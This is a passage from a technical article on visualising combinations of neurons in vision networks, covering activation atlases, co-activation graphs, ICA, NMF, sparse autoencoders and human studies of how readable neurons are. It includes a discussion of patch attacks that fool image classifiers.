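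The two patterns may also appear side by side without merging. This can easily happen when the program averages each neuron over the whole grid, as Olah and colleagues mostly did. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 on the left half of the image and 0 on the right, and neuron 2 is the reverse. Their averages add up to 1, the same as if both neurons were 0.5 everywhere, so a blend scores no higher. The fault is visible in the two neurons' grids, which have high values in different places.

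Lucent's guide *Native Objectives* says that maximising the average activation repeats a pattern across the image, whereas maximising the activation at one position should give a single copy. Lucent can also maximise a weighted sum of two neurons at one position, which forces both to respond to the same patch. The patterns may still sit next to each other inside that patch, since each neuron in a middle layer responds to a large area of the image.

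Some pairs of neurons should be maximised at different positions, though. The car neuron in layer 4c described earlier responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Maximising a window neuron and a wheel neuron at the same position would favour the wrong arrangement. A better objective would maximise the window neuron a few positions above the wheel neuron, with the spacing taken from the weights into the car neuron.

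An image optimised to activate two neurons together may show a combination that no real image produces, and this is the hardest fault to see in the picture. Optimisation can raise both values with patterns that don't occur in photographs, and the result may still look like a sensible blend. To check, the experimenter has to look for photographs in which both neurons are strongly active. Finding none is informative only if some would be expected by chance. If each neuron is active on 0.1 per cent of patches, we would expect only 0.1 patches in 100,000 to activate both by chance, so finding none would mean very little.

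### What to compare a joint picture with

Interpreting a joint picture requires pictures of each neuron alone, made with the same settings. If the separate pictures reach activations of 8 and 5, and the joint picture reaches 6 and 4, the joint picture keeps 75 per cent of the first neuron's maximum and 80 per cent of the second's. An optimised image can therefore activate both neurons strongly at once. If the joint picture reaches 7.9 and 0.3 instead, it is effectively a picture of the first neuron alone.

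Comparing one joint picture with one picture of each neuron isn't enough, because the same neuron can give different pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated sets of four images for single neurons, and the images in a set often emphasised different textures or fragments of objects. GPT-5.4 rated how clear the shared concept was in the sets for 100 random neurons, and the average was 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4. An apparent blend in a joint picture could therefore be something that one of the neurons produces alone on another run. Making several pictures of each kind would show whether the difference between joint and separate pictures is larger than the usual variation between runs.

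Visualising random pairs from the same layer shows how often people see a meaningful blend in any two neurons. The viewer should not know which pairs are random. If random pairs look as meaningful as the selected ones, either the selection method has not helped or the viewer sees meaning too readily.

The best way to check what the picture means is to look at photographs that strongly activate both neurons. For the black-and-white mosaic, these would ideally show grey tiling or similar patterns, but they may show something the blend did not suggest, such as newspaper pages. Looking at photographs that activate only one of the two also helps show what the second neuron adds.

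### Recent work on pairs

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to visualise pairs of neurons together in vision networks. Researchers still study relationships between neurons, but mostly through groups, statistics or ablation.

One approach is the co-activation graph, in which each neuron is a node and each link records how strongly two neurons' activations correlate over a set of inputs. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses standard graph-analysis tools to find clusters of linked neurons and to identify neurons connected to many influential others. It studies systems that learn to choose actions, but the calculation works equally well for an image classifier. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds co-activation graphs for individual layers of models that process both images and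 text, and describes the graphs as "not literal wiring diagrams". Two neurons can have a strong link because they respond to the same thing, even if neither affects the other and no later neuron combines their activations.

*Hedonic Neurons* measures non-additive effects by removing neurons one at a time and in pairs, as in the ablation formula given earlier. Neither a joint visualisation nor a co-activation graph shows these effects.

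### A two-dimensional slice

The images for any pair of neurons show only a two-dimensional slice of a 512-dimensional space. Looking at more pairs doesn't fully solve this, because three neurons can be jointly restricted even when every pair looks unrestricted.

Groups of neurons can also matter when the links between individual pairs are weak. In *Rare Events, Real Signals*, a neuron's chance of firing depended on how many of its correlated partners in the previous layer fired together. For many neurons this relationship resembled a ReLU, with little response until enough partners were active. Activity reliably indicated the image's class only when many partners fired at once, which was rare. Visualising any two partners would show little about those events.

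In the earlier example of 100 equally active neurons, a second neuron can add little. The activation vector is 84 degrees from the axis of any one of these neurons and 82 degrees from the sum of any two. The cosine of its angle to the sum of *m* of them is √m/10, so it takes 50 neurons to get within 45 degrees. Trying pairs would be a poor way to find those 50, whereas running the network on a photograph that produces the vector gives all of their values at once.

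## Visualising the combinations that real images produce

A researcher who starts from photographs doesn't have to choose which neurons to combine, because each photograph produces activation vectors that are already combinations. The researcher still has to turn the 512 numbers in a layer 4c vector into something a person can interpret.

### A grid of pictures for one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* offers two ways to visualise these combinations. The first sorts the neurons at one position by activation and shows each neuron's picture beside its value. This list can be hard to interpret because many neurons can be active together and their pictures can be nearly alike. For example, InceptionV1 has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. The reader also still has to imagine what the listed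 neurons represent together.

The second way makes one picture for the whole vector. The program takes the activation vector at a position as its direction *v* and optimises an image, starting from noise, to produce an activation vector that points the same way. Doing this at every position gives an activation grid, a 14 by 14 grid of small pictures laid out like the original photograph. Because the optimisation matches only the vector's direction, the pictures don't show how strong the activations were. The article scales the area of each picture by the length of its vector, so pictures for weaker activations are smaller.

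Each picture mixes everything the layer detects at its position. If an ear, some fur and a patch of grass all affect the vector, they all affect the picture. The article acknowledges that such concepts remain entangled, and describes an attempt to separate them using groups of neurons found by factorisation. An activation grid also covers only one photograph, and looking through thousands of grids would not give a clear overview of the layer.

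### Building an activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how to summarise many photographs. A million photographs produce 196 million activation vectors in layer 4c. The researchers kept one vector per photograph, from a random position away from the edges, because the image border distorts the activations there. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

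Next, they reduced each vector to two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together on a flat map. They drew a square grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell, neuron by neuron. With a grid of 20 by 20 cells, a million vectors would average 2,500 per cell. Finally, they optimised one picture for each average and put it in the cell's place on the map. They could also size the cells by the number of vectors in them to show roughly how common each kind of combination is.

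Let *v* be the cell's average and *h* the activation vector that the image produces. If the optimisation only maximises *h · v*, it can favour an image that strongly activates one neuron but not the others. Suppose *v* is (0.8, 0.6), and one image produces (10, 0) while another produces (5.6, 4.2). Their dot products with *v* are 8 and 7, so the first image scores higher even though it doesn't activate the second neuron.

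The atlas objective, introduced in the second section, avoids this by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle θ between *h* and *v*:

(h · v) × cosⁿ θ

The cosine is 0.8 for the first image and 1 for the second. With *n* = 4, the scores become 8 × 0.41 = 3.3 and 7, so the second image scores higher. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which also made atlases, used a fourth power and didn't let the angle factor fall below 0.1. A floor like this keeps the score from falling almost to zero when the image starts out nearly perpendicular to its target, as random noise may.

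The researchers also found that whitening the activations improved the pictures, though they said they did not fully understand why. Whitening rescales activation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, which stops a few directions with large variance from dominating.

### Estimating which classes a cell supports

Each cell in an atlas can carry the name of the class it supports most. To work this out, the researchers estimated how much each activation vector contributes to the score for class *c*, before the network turns its scores into probabilities:

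effect on *c* ≈ h₁ × (slope of score with respect to h₁) + … + h₅₁₂ × (slope with respect to h₅₁₂)

The slopes depend on the rest of the photograph, so the program calculates the estimate for each vector using the photograph it came from, then averages the estimates in the cell. In layer 5b, the last hidden layer, the scores are weighted sums of the activations, so the estimate is exact. In earlier layers the estimate is approximate because the calculation treats the rest of the network as linear.

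That can give the wrong answer where neurons interact. For example, the neuron from the second section computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). When both inputs are 1, its output is 1 and its slope with respect to each input is 1, so the estimated effect of switching off both inputs is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Switching them off would lower the output by only 1. When both inputs are 0.4, the slopes and the estimate are zero, even though the same inputs strongly affect the output at higher values.

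*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same approximation and discusses this problem. It argues that the estimate is well justified between adjacent layers, where the mapping is close to linear, and that across longer distances interactions don't dominate when the target is a high-level feature. The second claim rests on the researchers' experience with their own tools. According to the atlas article, the estimated effects in early layers are very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence of the class.

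### What the atlases of InceptionV1 contain

The atlas of layer 4c shows animal heads in its top left corner. Further down, it shows fur, then legs and feet on various surfaces, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and open water. The water cells support "starfish" and "hippopotamus" without showing either animal, and the layer doesn't seem to distinguish lakes from oceans. The other side of the map has a large region of people, which a reader would not expect from the list of 1,000 ImageNet classes because very few of them are about people. The cells in this region support classes for things that people wear or hold, such as "bow tie" and "flute".

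The researchers also traced paths across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd. These paths are less informative than they look, because a path that is smooth on the flat map may jump about in the original 512 dimensions, and because the researchers drew them after seeing the pictures.

Comparing atlases of different layers suggested how the network builds up its classes. In layer 4c, sand and water occupy separate parts of the map, and both support "sandbar". In layer 5b, one cell appears to contain the two together. The article interprets this as the network forming a new concept out of two old ones. Part of this may be simply because a position in a later layer covers more of the photograph, so it is more likely to include both sand and water. Averaging could also combine them if the cell contained some vectors for sand and others for water. Looking at the photographs that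 produced the cell's vectors would help to rule this out.

In the "fireboat" example, from layer 4d, the researchers faded out every cell that didn't support this class, and three clusters stood out, showing windows, cranes and water. The windows cluster supported "streetcar" even more strongly. According to the article, the background easily distinguishes the two classes, since a streetcar has buildings behind it and a fireboat has water. A picture of what excites a window neuron wouldn't show that several classes share windows as evidence, or what other evidence each class depends on.

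The article summarises the example as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'". The plus signs fairly describe the method, which estimates a separate effect for each cell. But each vector in the atlas comes from a different photograph, so the atlas can't show whether windows, cranes and water occur in the same images, or whether a later layer responds more strongly to all three together than their separate effects would add up to. Finding that out requires following the weights into later layers.

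### A baseball in a shark's mouth

To study one class more closely, the researchers built atlases from only the vectors that support it. Keeping every vector with a large enough effect on the class preserves useful evidence that would be lost by keeping only the vectors that support that class most. For example, fish often appear with snorkellers, but a fish vector may support a kind of fish more than it supports "snorkel", so the narrower rule would leave it out of the snorkel atlas.

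They then arranged the vectors for two similar classes by how much more each supported one class than the other. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the vectors favouring "scuba diver" included something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using the same combination of neurons for locomotives and air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", the vectors favouring the shark included a pattern of red and white that supported "baseball" more than any other class. The researchers thought it detected both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

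A combination of neurons can apparently be as polysemantic as a single neuron, so reading whole vectors doesn't remove the ambiguity. The article includes no test of whether pictures of single neurons would also have shown the overlap between baseballs and sharks.

These readings lead to testable predictions. If the network responds to stitching as it does to teeth, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should shift the classification towards shark. When the researchers pasted one in, the top class changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the top class became "baseball", as expected if the same detector supports both classes. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan shifted the classification towards "wok", but less effectively. The noodle cells had also shown a smaller difference between the two classes, so in this case the atlas gave some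 indication of the size of the effect as well as its direction.

### Testing the patches on many photographs

Because a single altered photograph could be a fluke, the researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original class for each comparison. The patches changed the top class to the intended one in about 40% of photographs. This rose to about 50% when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. They also compared each patch with one made of random noise, to check whether the patches worked simply by covering up the original object.

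The noise comparison was necessary, but a better one would also include ordinary objects that the atlas doesn't associate with either class. A patch of noise doesn't look much like a baseball, and pasting any distinct object into a photograph might push the network towards certain classes. The figure of 1 in 2 also overstates how often a single attempt works, because it counts the best of several attempts on each photograph.

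According to the article, patches optimised to fool a network are far more effective than the baseball. The baseball is interesting because people thought of it by looking at a map of the layer. The researchers also acknowledge that not every comparison reveals such a patch and that they tested only one network.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) replaced the person with a search. They optimised ten artificial patches to make the network mistake photographs of one class for another, and recorded the activation vectors the patches produced near its end. They then searched 265,457 ordinary images for the 300 with the most similar vectors, leaving out any that already looked like the target class to the network. They tested those 300 on 50 photographs and kept the ten that worked best.

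The search found working patches for all nine earlier examples that Casper and colleagues knew of, including three from the atlas article. Most of these patches resembled the ones people had found. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were real and that activation vectors can help locate them without anyone looking at a picture.

Casper and colleagues also give a better idea of how often such patches work. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five it was most easily confused with. Of the 50,000 patches they found, 6.9 per cent succeeded on at least half of the photographs. Only 10.4 per cent of patches cut from photographs of the target class did as well, so changing a classification by pasting something in at a random place is hard even when the patch comes from a real example of the target. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one patch in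 1,000 reached that level. The pairs in the atlas article, such as snorkel and scuba diver, are all closely related, so its success rates probably wouldn't extend to arbitrary pairs.

### When the average matches no image

Every vector in the sample comes from a photograph, but the pictures in an atlas show averages of these vectors, and an average may not resemble any of the vectors that went into it. For example, if half the vectors in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of the photographs produced.

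These are the activations of network B from the second section, where the two neurons are never active together. Optimising an image for (0.5, 0.5) in that network would end with one neuron active and the other at 0, so the picture would represent only half of the cell. In a real network, the optimisation might activate both neurons and produce a convincing blend that no photograph contains. The same picture could also come from a cell in which every photograph produced (0.5, 0.5). The sample contains the information needed to tell these cases apart, but averaging discards it.

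A short average vector can be a sign that a cell mixes dissimilar activations. If the vectors in a cell all have length 1 and point the same way, their average also has length 1, whereas the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.71. Rectified activations are never negative, so even unrelated vectors usually point partly the same way, and their average won't be close to zero. The length of a cell's average should be compared with the length of the average of vectors drawn at random from the whole sample. Showing a few of the original image patches beside each picture would be a simpler safeguard.

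In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) found apparent blends in InceptionV1 itself. One group of 398 activation vectors in layer 5a came from photographs of both birds and dogs, and the visualisation of the group's average seemed to combine the left profile of a bird's face with the right profile of a dog's.

They formed this group in the original high-dimensional space, not on a flat map. Their method divides the vectors into 70 overlapping ranges by length, clusters the vectors within each range, and links any clusters that share vectors. The resulting network can branch. Here one branch led to birds and another to mammals, so the mixed group may contain real intermediate cases as well as two kinds of vector that happen to fall together. Either way, clustering in the original space didn't prevent the blended picture.

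A flat map also distorts the data, because no two-dimensional layout can preserve all the distances between points in 512 dimensions. Rathore and colleagues found a branching structure in layer 4c that separated animals' legs from human faces. When they marked the vectors from this structure on maps made with UMAP and with t-SNE, a similar algorithm, the points were scattered across both maps. But the same vectors formed distinct clusters in a principal component analysis of about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding part of activation space. The structure seems to be real, but an atlas would have spread it over many cells.

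The atlas researchers also tried clustering the original vectors, with k-means and other methods. Judging by eye, they found the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret, and they preferred the flat map partly because a viewer can zoom in on it. A less attractive picture could still be more accurate, and the article leaves the choice between the methods open.

### Other limits of the atlas

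An atlas can only show combinations that occur in its sample. A combination might appear in one photograph in 10,000, at just one of the 196 positions. Among a million photographs, 100 would contain it, but sampling one random position from each would capture it only about 0.5 times on average. Even if the sample included it, averaging it with the thousands of other vectors in its cell would hide it. Atlases are therefore a poor way to look for rare combinations. The choice of photographs also affects what an atlas shows. Nearly all the people in the layer 4c atlas have a similar skin colour, which the researchers suspected came from the training photographs.

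UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same vectors, and so can one algorithm with different settings. Averaging over large cells can also hide a feature, much as wide bars can hide a peak in a histogram.

Two atlases are hard to compare because similar features land in unrelated places on the two maps. This affects atlases of different layers, and the researchers said it was hard to learn anything from comparing atlases of two slightly different networks. An atlas can't easily show, for example, what changed when someone retrained a network.

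For studying interactions, an atlas's most important limit is that it loses compositional structure. It doesn't show which neurons make up a combination, so a viewer can't work out what adding the cells for sand and water would represent. The researchers suspected that factorisation might recover some of this structure, but did not yet know how.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) applies the method to a single feature to show more about what causes it to respond. It selects images that strongly excite or inhibit the feature and maps the different ways they do so. It then runs each finished picture back through the network and colours the picture's border according to the feature's actual response. A standard atlas would benefit from the same step, which would reveal pictures that fail to produce the activations they are supposed to represent.

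### Atlases of newer networks

Atlases may suit vision transformers better than pictures of single axes. Rotating activation space doesn't change the distances between vectors, and their averages rotate with them. A map based on those distances therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and researchers can make one for the residual stream, where no axis is special.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, built an activation atlas for UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. Instead of sampling a position, they used the single vector that UNI keeps for the whole image. They looked at all 24 layers and chose layer 14, because earlier layers mostly represented simple patterns and later ones were fragmented. Instead of the angle-based objective, they minimised the squared distance between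 the generated image's vector and the cell's average, which makes the image match the average's length as well as its direction.

Four pathologists then labelled the pictures independently. Gustav and colleagues measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. For nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides, κ was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for the atlas and 0.31 for images optimised to maximise a single class score.

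Experts agreed more readily on pictures based on activations that real images produce than on pictures of one output unit at its extreme activation. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of picture used different layers and objectives, and because experts can agree on a wrong label. Still, it is one of the few measurements comparing atlas pictures with pictures of single units.

Agreement fell from 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer to 0.11 for eleven specific types. Agreement on the real images fell too, and Gustav and colleagues concluded that the ambiguity came from the tissue, not the method. But averaging could also have contributed. If similar cancers lie close together on the map, many of its cells will contain several types, and a picture of their average will be ambiguous even if each original image was clear.

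Other recent work avoids averages by inverting all the activations of one image together. *Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion* (2024) trained networks to rebuild images from the intermediate layers of two transformers, an image classifier and an object detector. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* did the same for several widely used image encoders, and also altered the activations before rebuilding the image. Certain rotations of activation space predictably changed the colours in the rebuilt image. Colour in these encoders therefore seems to depend on combinations of axes, which pictures of separate axes could easily miss. But the rebuilding network has learned what images usually look like, so some of the detail may come from that network rather than from the activations.

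*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different kind of map, for the vision transformer DINOv2. Each point is one of 32,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from the network's activations. The map shows parts that can be combined into activation vectors, whereas an atlas shows averages of whole vectors. Colouring the points by their importance for different tasks showed that classification used directions from all over the map, while estimating depth and outlining objects relied on smaller regions.

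To keep the directions realistic, they required each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. They argued that this guarantees directions typical of what the network produces. The guarantee is weaker than they claimed, because in the example of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average (0.5, 0.5) also meets the requirement, even if the network never produces anything like it.

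## Finding directions made of many neurons

An activation atlas shows whole combinations of neurons without showing their parts. To find the parts, researchers look for a set of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₖ that can rebuild every activation vector as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

The directions and the starting point *b*, which is often the layer's average, are the same for every photograph. The strengths z₁, z₂ and so on change from one vector to the next.

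Any 512 directions that span the space of layer 4c, including its 512 neuron axes, can rebuild the vectors perfectly, so accuracy alone isn't enough to pick out a good set. Each method therefore adds a restriction, which amounts to an assumption about how the layer works. Principal components have to be perpendicular and hold as much variance as possible. Other methods require strengths that are independent of one another, never negative, or mostly zero.

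### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the strengths vary independently, so that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. In terms of probabilities:

p(z₁, z₂, …, zₖ) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₖ)

Independence is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. Suppose a layer's activity comes from two independent properties, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Their sum and their difference are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so principal component analysis can't distinguish the original properties from these mixtures. But whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. ICA can reject the mixtures because one value helps predict the other. It can't do this if the properties follow bell curves, because then the mixtures are independent too.

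In Dey and colleagues' test with artificial stripe detectors, only ICA recovered all three properties: frequency (the spacing of the stripes), angle and phase (the position of the light and dark bands). Principal components fell short, and two other methods recovered none of the properties. These were non-negative matrix factorisation, described below, and locally linear embedding, which looks for a curved surface running through the data. With 16 components, ICA also found all seven properties the researchers expected in each of InceptionV1's first two layers. For example, one component ranged from widely spaced vertical edges to closely spaced ones.

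The test suits methods whose strengths can be negative as well as positive. An independent component can range from dark-to-light edges at one end to light-to-dark edges at the other, with the layer's average in the middle. A non-negative element ranges only from absent to present, so it can't represent a switch between opposites like this, although it may describe a wheel or a patch of fur well.

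The assumption of independence also looks less plausible in later layers, where wheels and windows tend to appear together. Dey and colleagues left those layers for future work, partly because nobody knows in advance which properties to expect there. Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as the layer has neurons, so it can't find every feature when there are more features than neurons.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

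Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts with a table *A* that has one row per activation vector and one column per neuron. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, where no entry of Z or D is negative

Each column of *D* is a dictionary element, and each row of *Z* gives the strengths for one activation vector. The program adjusts both tables to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Since no entry is negative, elements can't cancel each other, so the program has to build each vector by adding them.

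In a made-up example with three neurons, the elements are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The activation vector (2, 3, 1) is twice the first element plus the second. Neuron 2 is part of both elements, so a picture of that neuron alone might look like a mixture, even if each element stands for something simple.

The data may not be enough to determine which elements are right. Suppose the layer produces only (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The two elements above rebuild both vectors exactly, but so does a dictionary of the two vectors themselves. NMF can distinguish between these dictionaries only if some photographs contain one part without the other.

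*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used NMF on one photograph at a time. In layer 4c, a photograph gives a table of 196 rows and 512 columns. Factorising it into, say, six groups of neurons gives a picture for each group and a map of where in the photograph the group is active. Six pictures are much easier to take in than 512 values or 196 small pictures. But each photograph gives different groups, so the reader can't build up a list of names for the layer.

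### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has more elements than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few of them to rebuild any one vector. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give its two steps, which in the notation used here are

z = σ(E(h − b)) and ĥ = b + Dz

The encoder *E* computes the strengths, and σ sets many of them to zero. The columns of the decoder *D* are the dictionary elements, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise

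‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector, and the second penalises using many elements. In the TopK version, σ instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

The earlier example with three features in two neurons shows what sparsity adds. Fur was (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and water (0.7, 0.7). An SAE with these three elements can rebuild the vector (0.7, 0.7) as fur and wheels at 0.7 each, for a total strength of 1.4, or as water at 1. The penalty favours water, which is probably correct if fur and wheels rarely appear together. ICA couldn't find three directions in a layer of two neurons. NMF can already rebuild every vector exactly from the two neuron axes, so adding a direction for water wouldn't reduce its error.

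The same penalty can hide an interaction between two features. Suppose wheels and windows have perpendicular elements of length 1 and are both present at strength 1. Using both elements gives a penalty of 2, while using a single element of length 1 pointing halfway between them gives √2, or about 1.41. If the two features usually appear together, training may produce one "car" element, and the dictionary will no longer show that the layer represents wheels and windows separately.

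Klotz and colleagues list this merging among the known faults of SAEs. Another is splitting, where several elements share one concept. A third is absorption, where a general element stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. A "dog" element, for example, might not respond to huskies because the dictionary also has a "husky" element.

### How many neurons an element uses

An element could turn out to be little more than a neuron axis. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, measured this with an axis-alignment score, using a formula that Patrik Hoyer published in 2004. For an element *d* in a layer of *p* neurons,

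H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights, ignoring signs, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 if the element uses a single neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally.

Suppose an element gives 16 of the 512 neurons in layer 4c a weight of 0.25 and the rest a weight of 0. The weights add up to 4 and the length is 1, so

H = (22.63 − 4) / (22.63 − 1) ≈ 0.86

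This score is close to 1, but the element is still about 76 degrees from the nearest neuron axis, so an element can score high even when no single neuron comes close to matching it. The score also depends on the layer's width. The same 16 equal weights would score 0.57 in a layer of 64 neurons and 0.93 in one of 2,048.

Colin and colleagues found average scores of 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, an older convolutional network. In a layer of 512 neurons, those scores would correspond to equal weights on about 195 and 166 neurons. They took ResNet50's lower score as a sign that it has more superposition. But they fitted only ten elements at a time, and when ten elements have to account for a whole layer's activity, each will cover many neurons with or without superposition. An element can also use many neurons even when the layer has no more features than neurons.

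### Asking people to compare neurons and elements

In their main experiments, Colin and colleagues tested whether people find dictionary elements easier to recognise than neurons. The March 2026 version of their paper reports three online experiments with 16,835 responses and 481 participants, 392 of whom completed the study and passed its checks.

The researchers chose 80 neurons in each network, from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used NMF to factorise the layer's activations on those photographs into ten dictionary elements. They paired the neuron with the element that was most often the strongest.

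The task was much like the one Borowski and colleagues used. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or element and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating set. Each person saw either 40 neurons or 40 elements.

Participants in the first experiment could take a shortcut. If the weakly activating photographs all showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the neuron detects. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore looked for weakly activating photographs of the same classes of object as the strongly activating ones, and used a broader category when they couldn't find a match.

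| Experiment | Network | Objects matched | Correct with neurons | Correct with elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with elements in all three experiments. In ResNet50, the advantage grew from 4.7 points to 8.9 after the researchers matched the objects, so the shortcut doesn't explain it. But they acknowledged that the matching only partly removed the problem.

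The paper reports how accuracy changed with depth, but not the accuracy for each layer. Elements became easier to recognise in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues concluded that the advantage of a dictionary increases with depth. The evidence is fairly convincing for ResNet50 but less so for VGG16, where the correlations for neurons and elements are not far apart.

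The choice between neurons and elements also affected which network looked easier to interpret. The two networks did not differ significantly when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 led by 3.6 points when judged by elements (p = 0.016). An earlier automated comparison of neurons by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had put VGG16 slightly ahead, at 89.3 per cent against 87.4. Rankings of networks by how readable their neurons are may therefore partly reflect how closely each network's features line up with its neuron axes.

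### Coherent images and faithful elements

An element can have coherent top images even if the network doesn't use it. If someone sorted photographs by average colour, participants would easily match a new green photograph to a set of green ones, but we would learn nothing about the network from this. Colin and colleagues therefore checked how sensitive the class scores were to each element by multiplying the element's strength by the slope of the score. Elements mattered about as much as neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. This evidence is useful, but it relies on the same straight-line approximation as activation atlases, which can be wrong where neurons interact.

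The task also covers only a small part of a neuron's range, because the strongly activating photographs came from its top 150 among 50,000, or 0.3 per cent. Oikarinen and Weng found that photographs ranked that high account for very little of a neuron's total effect. Dictionary elements may behave more consistently at moderate activation strengths, but this experiment doesn't show it.

The pairing may have favoured the dictionary too. Each element was the most common of ten, whereas the neuron was the one the researchers had started with. They argued that picking an element at random would have been unfair because some of the ten would capture only noise. That is reasonable for a one-to-one comparison, but it doesn't show how readable the other nine are. They also used only one factorisation method, on a few hundred photographs at a time, so the result may not hold for an SAE trained on a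 whole layer.

Another problem with this kind of trial is that the real baseline can be well above 50 per cent. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated trials from an earlier study of neurons but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about the neuron. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. The baseline therefore differs between networks, and it might also differ between neurons and elements, although the control didn't test this.

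Klindt and colleagues compared more methods in 2023, using their automatic index of how similar a direction's top images look. In the early ResNet50 layer where they also tested pairs of neurons, K-means scored highest, above single neurons, principal and independent components, NMF and an SAE. K-means sorts activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. It did just as well when limited to the less coherent half of the neurons, so neurons that look meaningless alone may still form readable groups.

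But K-means assigns each vector to a single cluster rather than breaking it into parts, so it is odd that it scored best if the aim is to find what a combination consists of. The index may favour directions whose top images come from one tight cluster.

### Testing dictionaries of vision transformers

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* criticised the old task and introduced two new ones, which it applied to the SAE elements of six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised image for an element, nine photographs that activated it strongly and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, and others described it in a few words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

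On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, elements from a transformer trained with class labels scored 86. Four widely used general-purpose models of about the same size scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Performance on tasks such as classification didn't predict these scores, though with only six models the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Models whose elements were active in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks.

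Participants were most confident about DINOv2's elements, but these had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between descriptions. So even if most elements in a dictionary seem clear to someone looking through it, they may not be. The study didn't test the transformers' neurons, so it doesn't show whether the elements were an improvement on them.

Klotz and colleagues compared SAE elements with labels people had given to images. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 elements on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. One set of images showed birds, with labels for details such as breast pattern, and the other showed everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they looked for the element that was active on most images with that label and few others, then tried groups of up to three elements. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single elements did.

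The matching counts a concept as present if any element in the group is active. This works for a concept that the SAE has split into alternatives, such as two elements for different kinds of spots, but not for a concept that requires two elements at once, such as a striped belly. A group with one element for stripes and one for bellies would also pick out plain bellies and striped wings. The better scores for groups are therefore evidence of splitting, but the test would miss many concepts that depend on an interaction between elements.

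A match with a label may also be a coincidence of what appears together in photographs. To check, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one thing at a time, for example giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. For the birds, their score is

(average change in the elements for the added attribute) − (average change in the elements for the removed attribute)

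If the elements for "spotted" switch on in 40 per cent of the edited pairs, and those for "plain" switch off in 30 per cent, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

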